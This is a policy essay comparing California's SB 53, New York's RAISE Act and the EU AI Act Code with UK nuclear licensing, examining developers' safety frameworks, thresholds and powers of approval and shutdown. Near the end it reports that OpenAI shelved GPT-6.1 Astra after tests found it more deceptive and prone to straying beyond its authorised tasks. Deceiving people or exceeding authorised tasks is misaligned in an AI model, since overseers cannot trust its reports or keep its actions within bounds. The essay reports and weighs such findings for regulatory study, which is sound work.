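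OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that this model had not shown such autonomy in its tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

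The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute was a real version of Birch's case. It was mainly about what OpenAI had promised, and only indirectly about whether GPT-5.3-Codex was safe enough to release. If OpenAI had never mentioned the extra safeguards, the Midas Project would have had no promise to cite. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, made a similar point when he described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

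The group made a second allegation in September, about OpenAI's Astra models. It said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim is simpler because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since acted against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

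The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public and failed to follow its own internal policies, which are the kinds of wrong that SB 53 also addresses. It also alleges that OpenAI lacked the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public". SB 53's penalty clause does not clearly support a claim that safeguards were inadequate, but public nuisance law might. If the court accepts that claim, California will have something closer to a safety standard for frontier developers, though the standard will come from a judge's view of a particular incident and not from the law on frameworks.

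The European Commission may soon test its own powers over the same events and similar ones involving Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office was already making inquiries in October, when lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered this conduct. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open before the end of the month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers.

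Both companies have signed the Code. If the investigations go ahead, the Commission will have to decide whether to judge the companies mainly by whether they kept the promises in their frameworks or by whether their protections met Article 55.

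## What developers have written in their frameworks

Developers published safety frameworks for almost two years before any of these laws applied, and some now keep a voluntary framework alongside the one required by law. Whether California can enforce a company's promise depends on which document contains it.

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. It published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". This document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it prepares under the EU Code. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

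Anthropic also has two frameworks. It describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate, public Frontier Compliance Framework. The voluntary policy shows how the company reasons about risk. But if Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in that policy, the Attorney General would first have to show that the policy is part of the framework California enforces.

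xAI wrote a framework expressly for SB 53 in December 2025 (xAI (2025)) and issued a new version in June 2026 (xAI (2026)) that follows the structure of the EU Code. The other two texts are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in version 3.1, and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Developer | Threshold for helping novices make biological weapons | What must happen when a model crosses it | Remaining risk ruled out |
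|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Meaningful" help, compared with the tools of 2021 | "Appropriate" safeguards before release | Any above an "acceptable" level, with no figure |
| Google DeepMind | Help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A safety case and internal approval before external release | Any above an "acceptable" level, with no figure |
| Meta | Could "substantially contribute" to a listed scenario | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" before release | A substantial contribution to a listed scenario |
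| Anthropic (voluntary policy) | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training | Protections at least as strong as the present ones | No fixed level; Anthropic weighs risks against benefits |
| xAI (June 2026) | None set out | A decision that the risk is acceptable before release | Any above an "acceptable" level, with no figure |

### Where the thresholds lie

The four thresholds for biological weapons are alike, and each depends on an adjective or adverb. Suppose 40 per cent of novices in a trial complete most of the steps toward a pathogen with a model's help. The imaginary companies Alder and Birch would know that this exceeded their limit of 30 per cent, but the real companies would have to decide whether it was "meaningful", "significant" or "substantial", and two of them could reasonably disagree.

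The wording is better on the choice of baseline. OpenAI's baseline for novices is what people could do in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines stop the threshold from rising every time someone releases a better model. If developers instead compared each model with last year's, it could look harmless because it adds only a little to the one before.

Some thresholds for other risks are much more exact. Meta gives a model simple hacking puzzles and measures the share it solves within ten attempts. If that share reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" risk and holds back the planned deployment until it has run harder tests. Anthropic's models would reach one of its thresholds for automated AI research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Although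 this threshold includes a number, Anthropic admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Some published frameworks also have gaps. The EU Code requires measurable risk tiers for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's public text has none and describes the company's approach as exploratory. The June version of xAI's framework refers to risk tiers for every category of risk but doesn't set out any. Both companies may have included more in the full versions that signatories must give the EU's AI Office, but a reader in California has only the published text.

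### What the developer must then do

The strongest commitment about safeguards in the five current texts may be Anthropic's. Its current protections against biological misuse include "classifiers", programs that check conversations with the model for dangerous content. Anthropic promises to keep these at least as robust as its first version and to maintain equal or stronger measures over time. An outsider with access to the first and current versions could test whether it had done so, but the promise is in the voluntary policy.

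Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its critical levels, but an internal body decides whether the case is good enough. The company also recommends a level of security for each threshold but allows itself to use a lower one if it judges that adequate. For misuse risks, it requires safeguards on the model's behaviour only before external release, so staff may use and continue developing the model without them.

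Meta's framework makes a weaker security promise at its highest risk level than at the level below. At the "high" level, Meta promises access controls and security protections to prevent theft or tampering. At the "critical" level, it promises to prevent them only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A British nuclear licensee could reject a safety measure because of its cost only if that cost were grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under Meta's wording, a company could reject a worthwhile measure simply because it was bad for business.

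The firmest promises tend to be about procedure. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. OpenAI promises to reassess its framework at least once every 12 months. The wording is weaker on the safety of a particular model. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts whether its safeguards are sufficient. It reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is cautious, but it does not promise to do so again.

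xAI provides the most striking example. If it determines that keeping a system running would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a risk", it "may" shut the system down temporarily. By its own description the increase is unjustified, and it still has not promised to act.

Some of this discretion is sensible, because a developer cannot know whether a filter, a restricted release or more training will fix a problem it has not yet met. Condition 28 of a nuclear licence does not specify the remedy for a failed pump test either. But the licensee must take some action, whereas a developer that has written "may" can do nothing and still comply with its framework.

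### How much risk may remain

None of the five current frameworks sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or a maximum expected number of deaths. Meta's comes closest, requiring safeguards to reduce the risk to that of a model that could not substantially contribute to any of the framework's catastrophic scenarios. This is a limit, but Meta decides what counts as substantial.

Google DeepMind makes proportionality central to its decision and writes of "balancing safety with innovation". It also allows weaker security where it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. A developer that may weigh benefits against risks has not ruled out any particular level of risk, since a large enough benefit could justify a large risk.

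Anthropic is the most open about this. It promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it allows for going ahead even while AI systems like its own impose a high risk on the world. If it decides to go ahead largely because its own models add little to that risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish its reasoning, including what it knows about competitors' safeguards. These rules are demanding about who decides and what they must disclose, but they do not set a limit on risk.

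### Two clauses on biological weapons

Meta has written one of the most specific clauses on this subject. It tests models on BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons. A model above the "moderate" level must refuse or respond safely at least 80 per cent of the time, or at least 40 per cent when testers use a typical range of attacks to get around its safeguards.

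Suppose the model handles 380 of 500 test requests safely, or 76 per cent. If Meta released the model in California with that result, the Attorney General could try to use it to prove a breach. Meta would reply that it introduced the figures as "an illustrative example" and reserved the right to change its tests. The Attorney General would probably have the better argument, because Meta also states that its acceptance criteria include these figures. If the model handled 405 requests safely, or 81 per cent, Meta would have an equally clear defence on the first figure.

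The second figure is less clear. It might mean that 40 per cent of the requests must withstand every attack, or that the model must reach 40 per cent against each attack separately, which is easier. Meta also chooses which attacks are typical, though it promises to list and justify them.

Neither figure is demanding. The model could give unsafe answers to 100 of the 500 requests without any attack, and to 300 under attack.

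xAI's June framework deals with the same risk much more loosely. The company will release a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, after considering the tests, the safeguards and a safety margin. A court could hold xAI to carrying out the evaluations and making the decision before release. If xAI skipped either, it would be in breach. But if its managers looked at poor results and decided that the risk was acceptable, the Attorney General would have no figure in the framework to use against them.

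The Attorney General might try two other arguments. The first is that a framework that mentions risk tiers but does not include them may not be a "compliant document", because SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it sets its thresholds. The second is that SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and xAI states that it conducts "state-of-the-art" evaluations, as the EU's Code requires. Using a fifty-question quiz might therefore put xAI in breach in California, although SB 53 does not itself require good tests.

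This argument applies even more strongly to OpenAI, because it commits to keeping its whole framework state-of-the-art. A company that uses the same text for California and Europe may let California enforce a European standard. A court could still read a phrase as general as "state-of-the-art" as a description of the company's aims, so a specific promise would be much safer for a prosecutor to rely on.

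### Whether legal force made the texts vaguer

Penalties for broken promises give a company a reason to write loosely, but whether developers have done so is harder to establish.

xAI's framework provides the clearest evidence of a text becoming vaguer. The version dated 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. xAI planned to add more limits. Six months later, the new version contained none, and xAI gave no reason for removing them.

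Several sentences in the June version of xAI's framework match, word for word, the framework OpenAI had published a month earlier. One of them includes the words "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". xAI's framework has no risk tiers, while OpenAI's has them for most categories. If xAI borrowed the wording, that would explain why it refers to tiers its own framework lacks, but not why it dropped its numbers.

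The change probably weakens outsiders' ability to check on xAI more than it weakens the restraints on the company. The old limit offered little protection, because a model that lied on 49 per cent of the MASK questions would have passed, but outsiders could run the test and see whether xAI had met the limit. The newer text is better in some ways, such as describing the assessment process more fully and expressly barring xAI from proceeding when it finds a risk unacceptable.

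Other frameworks became stricter. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the company's April revision "more rigorous". This is Meta's own judgement, but the revision does contain the numerical limits on hacking and biological weapons, which Meta published after SB 53 took effect. Google DeepMind's revision the same month added lower capability levels for risks that are significant but not severe, and raised the recommended security for several critical levels. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges it an improvement overall but finds the new one-paragraph governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement.

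Anthropic's policy has become less binding. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only with the required safeguards. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic gives competition as its reason for the change. The theory that developers promise less when their promises become legally enforceable fits the timing but explains this case poorly, because Anthropic treats the policy as voluntary and complies with SB 53 through another document.

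Anthropic had also loosened its policy before any of these laws applied. Anthropic (2026) records that in October 2024 it disclosed finishing a set of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. The revised policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed testing. It also dropped a requirement for a specific safety margin that Anthropic's methods could not reliably measure. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility. A company can therefore be uncomfortable with precise commitments even when it can't be fined for breaking them.

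Legal force has had a clearer effect on where companies put their promises. The Midas Project's complaint in February 2026 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). Three months later OpenAI published the separate Governance Framework and named it as its document for SB 53. The timing does not establish why. OpenAI may have wanted to keep its more ambitious promises where the Attorney General could not enforce them, or it may equally have been preparing for the EU's enforcement powers, which began in August. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned only explaining how its practices fit the new laws.

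The separation between the two frameworks may not be complete. OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices, and a prosecutor could cite that sentence to bring the older framework into a case.

Five companies are too few to show a general trend, and each had several reasons to revise its text. A larger comparison could start from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies. Four of these five developers have since replaced the versions it lists. California could also influence the next round of drafting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) includes how detailed frameworks should be among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53.

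### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some frameworks let a developer take account of rivals' weaker safeguards. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a rival's model is equally capable and poorly safeguarded. It can also treat its security as adequate if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

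The reasoning is partly sound. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will use the model without a filter, so a costly filter on a second model may prevent few attacks. But a second unprotected model gives an attacker an alternative if the first company fixes or withdraws its own. Any developer can also make the same argument, so two companies can each use the other's weak safeguards to justify their own, and neither has to reduce the risk. If Cedar releases a poorly protected model, Alder can cite it as a reason to relax its safeguards, since doing so adds little risk, and Cedar can then cite Alder's model as a reason not to improve.

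OpenAI adopted a more guarded version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. The Governance Framework contains no such clause, but it leaves "acceptable" undefined, so OpenAI could apply the same reasoning there without announcing anything.

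Anthropic ties its commitments to what its competitors do. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. It therefore declines to promise the full industry-wide measures on its own. It does promise to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that has passed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

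The second promise rewards caution across the industry, but one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision with the company.

A British nuclear licensee can rely on another site's practice only if that practice is good enough to meet the law. SB 53 sets no such minimum, so a developer whose framework allows for rivals with weaker safeguards can lower its own to match and still comply.

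## Approval, permission and the power to stop

A company that writes its own safety plan can later weaken it, go ahead with work the plan does not support, or continue when it should stop. ONR has powers to prevent each of these, while the authorities responsible for the three AI instruments have far fewer.

| | British nuclear site | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
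| Changing the plan | ONR can insist on approving any part of the arrangements, and every later change to that part | Developer publishes a material change within 30 days | Same as California | Signatory sends the change to the AI Office within five business days |
| Starting the next step | ONR can require its consent | No consent needed | Disclosure statement, with no safety test | No consent needed |
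| Stopping | ONR can order a shutdown | No power in SB 53 | No power in the RAISE Act | Commission can request withdrawal, and fine a provider that refuses |

### Changing the plan

Most licence conditions that require adequate arrangements include the same two provisions. If ONR specifies any part of the arrangements, the licensee must submit that part to ONR for approval. Once ONR has approved it, the licensee may not change it unless ONR approves the change. ONR's handbook repeats these provisions for training, emergencies, maintenance and well over a dozen other subjects.

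ONR doesn't have to use this power. If it has specified nothing, the licensee may rewrite its training programme without asking anyone, as long as the new programme is adequate. ONR can also approve only part of an arrangement. For example, it might approve the monthly test of an emergency pump without approving the rest of the maintenance schedule. The licensee could not then extend the test interval to six weeks without ONR's agreement. The nuclear safety committee's terms of reference are an exception and always need approval. ONR may later withdraw an approval, and it may agree to suspend an approved operating rule temporarily if circumstances make that necessary.

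A developer in California or New York needs nobody's approval to change its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change. If Alder, the imaginary company with a demanding framework, cut the outside testing its framework requires to one week on 1 March 2027, the public might not see the new rule until 31 March. Readers might infer the change sooner from the report that Alder must publish with any new model. Neither law defines "material", so Alder itself would initially judge whether it had to justify the change.

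New York requires an official's agreement on one small matter, the schedule on which large developers send the state their summaries of internal-use risk. California lets them choose any reasonable schedule, but under the New York State Senate bill, the new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any schedule other than every three months. The office cannot refuse a developer's capability thresholds. It may make rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks, but this would not give it the power to reject them.

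If Alder had signed the EU Code, it would have to give the AI Office the unredacted update within five business days of approving it internally. An update approved on 1 March would be due by Monday 8 March, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework had changed. The Code also requires a signatory to keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art". Cutting the tests to one week could break that commitment if other providers test for longer. But the Office would learn of the change only after Alder had adopted it, and the Code does not require the Office's agreement.

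ONR's control extends to the organisation that carries out the plan. Under Condition 36, a licensee must classify any change to its structure or resources by safety significance and justify it in writing, and ONR can direct the licensee to halt the change. A nuclear operator that wanted to halve its maintenance department would have to show that the smaller department could still do the work. If an AI developer wanted to halve the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, the only obstacle under the state laws would be any commitment it had made about that team in its own framework.

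### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a very different third version. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy committed the company to pause model development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The new version dropped that commitment but kept the protections already in use. It also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop state-backed attackers from stealing model weights, from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

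Anthropic's main reason was competition, but it gave others. Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than it hoped. Some protections it had foreseen for future models might be impossible for one company to provide, and it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest of its security levels "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined these protections loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

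The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who had followed the policy closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some of them decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, were also critical at first. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they pointed out that the old commitment had always been conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund came to view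 the change more favourably, preferring an honest account of what Anthropic would do to a promise it would not keep. They added that the new system still leaves Anthropic to set its own goals and judge its own progress.

Their preference is reasonable if those are the only two choices. A regulator with a power of approval would add a third: holding the company and its competitors to the same promise, which would remove much of the competitive reason for the change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes close to this view, suggesting that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate.

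SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic made the change, but did not govern it, because Anthropic complies with the law through a separate document. The law would not have stopped the change anyway, since Anthropic published the new text and its reasons at once. Anthropic had argued in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that the law would prevent developers from abandoning their safety commitments "quietly". This is correct, but the law still allows developers to abandon those commitments if they do so openly.

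Anthropic's procedure for amending its policy is stricter than either state law requires. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version no later than the day it takes effect, while the state laws allow a delay of up to 30 days.

The policy's later history also gives a fair argument against requiring approval for everything. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The 2 April version mostly clarified the text, while the 29 April version made the policy stricter by letting the Trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In July, Anthropic made clear that it would not treat its threshold for automated AI research as crossed while overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if it estimated that progress would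 be dramatically slower without AI tools. An official who had to approve all five versions would have spent much of the time on minor edits. ONR avoids this problem because it can choose what needs its approval. A regulator with the same power over AI frameworks could require approval for changes to thresholds, such as the one in July, and let developers correct wording without it.

### A plant modification under Condition 22

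Condition 22 governs modifications to existing nuclear plant. The licence defines "modification" to include repairs, refurbishment and changes to a safety case, so a licensee replacing the electrical controls on a power station's emergency pump with software cannot avoid the condition by calling the work a repair.

The licensee first classifies the modification by its safety significance. The condition does not fix the classes. A site might use four, with Class 1 for changes that could lead to a serious release of radiation if badly designed or carried out. The new controls would probably be Class 1, because a software fault could stop the pump from starting when the reactor needed it. A new light fitting in the pump room might be Class 4. A licensee in a hurry has a motive to choose too low a class, but ONR can require it to submit its classification method for approval.

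Next, the licensee writes documents to justify the safety of the change. For the pump, these would have to cover what happens if the software freezes or loses power, and how staff could start the pump by hand. Where appropriate, the licensee sends the documents to ONR.

The licensee also divides the work into stages where appropriate. In this case, staff might install the new controls beside the old ones, test them without connecting them to the pump, connect them while the reactor is shut down, and then return the pump to service. A *hold point* is a stage of work that may not begin until someone with authority has agreed. The licensee can set some hold points for itself, for example by having its nuclear safety committee consider the test results before anyone connects the controls. If the licensee intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR and give its reasons.

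ONR can add its own hold points by specifying that the licensee needs its consent to begin the modification or to move from one stage to the next. Suppose the safety case assumes that the pump starts within 30 seconds, but in tests the software sometimes takes two minutes to start it. ONR can refuse consent to connect the controls. It can also direct the licensee to halt the whole modification, which may then resume only with ONR's consent.

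A modification needs consent from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) only where ONR has asked for it, so the licensee can, for example, change a light fitting under its own arrangements. The same system of stages and consents applies to building a plant, bringing it into service and dismantling it. ONR can also require a plant that has shut down for maintenance to stay shut until ONR consents to a restart.

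A new AI model also goes through stages. A developer trains it, lets staff use it, perhaps offers it to a few trusted customers, and then releases it to everyone. Under the EU Code, a signatory chooses "trigger points" along the way, such as a certain amount of training, at which it runs brief evaluations in addition to the full assessment before release. If the signatory later makes a deliberate change that seriously undermines its case for the model's safety, it must reassess the risks and update its report to the AI Office before releasing the changed version. It can do less for a model it shows is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

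This resembles much of Condition 22, including the classification and the written justification, but only the company decides whether to proceed. The Code requires the framework to describe whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on that decision, and a company could answer that they have none. Birch went past a hold point it had set for itself, having given its outside testers one week instead of four. If it had needed a regulator's consent, it would have had to explain the missing three weeks before the release, but without that requirement the authorities could only pursue it afterwards.

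California and New York require less. The developer decides which modifications are substantial enough to need a new public report. Both laws let it publish that report on release, so no one can read the report and object beforehand.

### New York's disclosure statement

One section of New York's law reads like a licensing rule. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs.

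The statement is mainly administrative. The developer gives its name, any other names it trades under, its main business address, its offices in New York and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50 per cent or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially.

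None of this concerns whether the model is safe. Cedar, with its fifty-question quiz, could fill in the form as easily as Alder. The office may ask for further information in the statement, which might include a copy of the framework. But the New York State Senate bill gives it no ground to reject a complete and truthful statement because the framework is poor.

An application for a nuclear site licence also begins with forms about the company, but they are a small part of it. ONR may grant the licence once it is satisfied that the applicant has adequate arrangements and the organisational capability to manage safety. The applicant must also submit an adequate report showing that the site is suitable. Even after granting the licence, ONR can require the licensee to get permission before starting any construction that matters to nuclear safety.

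The disclosure statement is better described as a register of developers than as a system of permission, but it still has some practical value. After a serious incident, officials would know who owned the company and whom to call, and the fees give the office income that does not depend on winning penalties in court.

### Orders to stop

Condition 31 of a nuclear licence lets ONR order the licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site within a period ONR specifies. The licensee may not start it up again without ONR's consent. The condition does not require ONR to show that the licensee has broken a rule or that anyone has been hurt, so ONR could shut down a plant even if the licensee had followed its own arrangements perfectly, if those arrangements turned out to be unsafe.

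The European Commission gained a comparable but weaker power on 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. It may also request protections against a risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers during that dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

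This power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure. But the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. A provider willing to risk a fine might keep its model on sale during the dispute.

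The European Commission also intends to use the power sparingly. It prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss with providers how they assess and reduce risks, and it says its formal powers are available where those talks are not enough. This approach is sensible for a company that is trying to comply but poorly suited to an emergency, although nothing in Article 93 obliges the Commission to talk first.

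The two powers differ more in what they cover. ONR can stop any process on a site, whether or not the licensee sells what it produces. The Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall applies to models on the EU market. It does not obviously allow the Commission to stop a company from training a model or using it internally, though a request for protections might have some of that effect. Models can also do harm before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

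Neither state law contains a power to stop a model, although there is a proposal to create one in California. If Birch discovered that a critical safety incident posed an imminent risk of death, both laws would require it to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but the authority would need some other law to make Birch turn the model off. The California Legislature did provide for court orders to stop misconduct, but only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and the remedy in SB 53 when a developer breaks its framework is a penalty.

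### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government has shown that it can take a model off the market without a frontier safety law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict what technology may go to foreign countries and people. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

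An executive order the same month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government had created one in practice.

This was quick, and in one respect it was stronger than anything in the three AI instruments, because two leading models were unavailable for almost three weeks. Its serious weakness as a method of safety regulation is that developers, unlike nuclear licensees, cannot find out in advance what they must do to satisfy it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing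 Framework*, 2026). A company in that position may learn to stay on good terms with officials without learning how to make a model safer. Export controls are also an uncertain basis for ordering a developer to fix a model that is dangerous to people at home, because they exist to govern who receives a technology.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also stop a release themselves. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

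This is good evidence that a company's own standards can restrain it. OpenAI gave up a planned release in a competitive market, and no official is known to have ordered it to. A defender of the state laws could add that such standards are harder to ignore once they are in a framework that the Attorney General can enforce. But if this standard existed only in internal documents, or in the judgement of OpenAI's safety staff, the company could have relaxed it without breaking its framework.

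OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and had to satisfy only itself that the model was fit to release. By contrast, a nuclear licensee that shuts down a plant at ONR's direction must persuade ONR that the plant is fit to restart.

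## How the authorities learn whether a framework works

A regulator cannot tell whether a plan is good enough just by reading it. A nuclear operator's maintenance schedule can look sensible while the pump it covers fails half its tests, and an AI developer's framework can describe a filter that any determined user can get past. Someone outside the company who knows enough to recognise a problem has to see how the arrangements work in practice.

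### What ONR can see at a nuclear site

ONR sends inspectors to examine work and question staff. It also decides how closely to watch each site, at one of three levels of attention: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records that it moved Hartlepool power station to significantly enhanced attention that year and returned Devonport dockyard to routine. ONR had also set seven cyber security outcomes for the company at Sellafield to achieve. It checked them in November 2025, reduced its attention from significantly enhanced to enhanced, and agreed five more outcomes for the next two years. Some inspections follow a theme across the whole industry, and for 2026–27 ONR (2025) chose conventional health and safety and fire safety.

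Inspectors can also ask for documents. Under Condition 6, a licensee must keep adequate records to show that it complies with its licence, and must give ONR copies of any that ONR specifies. Condition 14 gives ONR the same access to safety cases. ONR does not need to suspect a breach first. An inspector worried about an emergency pump could ask for ten years of test reports and the analysis behind the monthly test.

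Condition 7 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for notifying, recording, investigating and reporting incidents on the site. According to ONR's handbook, these arrangements must cover incidents that other conditions require the licensee to report, any that ONR specifies, and any that the licensee considers it necessary to report. The condition sets no minimum number of injuries or amount of damage. ONR can add a new kind of incident without waiting for Parliament to change the law.

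The nuclear safety committee under Condition 13 lets ONR follow arguments inside the company. The licensee must send ONR the qualifications and experience of every member, and ONR can object to any of them. ONR can also specify matters that the licensee must put to the committee, and ask for the papers the committee considered. Every licensee must also send ONR the committee's meeting records and a notice of any advice it rejects. If the imaginary developer Birch had been under the same rules, and its committee had advised against cutting outside testing from four weeks to one, Birch could still have overruled the committee but would have had to notify a regulator.

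All this takes people and money. ONR had an average of 658 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025/26, including support staff as well as inspectors, and spent £105.7 million. The nuclear industry provided £98.5 million of its £105.5 million income, or about 93 per cent, mostly through charges that recover the cost of regulating it. (ONR's work also includes security, transport and accounting for nuclear material, so nuclear safety does not take up the whole budget.)

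### What AI developers publish and send

In California and New York, the authorities depend mainly on what developers write about themselves. A large developer must summarise, alongside its risk assessments for each new model, how much outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

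Publication is still useful because outsiders can compare a developer's framework with what it publishes about its models. The Midas Project, which has no legal powers, did this with OpenAI and accused the company in February of breaking SB 53, Fortune reported. But readers see only the tests that the developer chose to run. Readers of Cedar's report could learn that the company had relied on a fifty-question quiz, but not how its model would do in a proper trial.

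Redactions can hide more information. Developers must keep the unredacted text, but SB 53 does not give any official a right to read it on request. The Attorney General could demand it in an investigation, but an investigation normally starts because somebody already suspects a problem. ONR can read a nuclear licensee's documents without suspecting a problem first.

Both state laws also require large developers to submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless another schedule applies. Californian summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them. Both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests.

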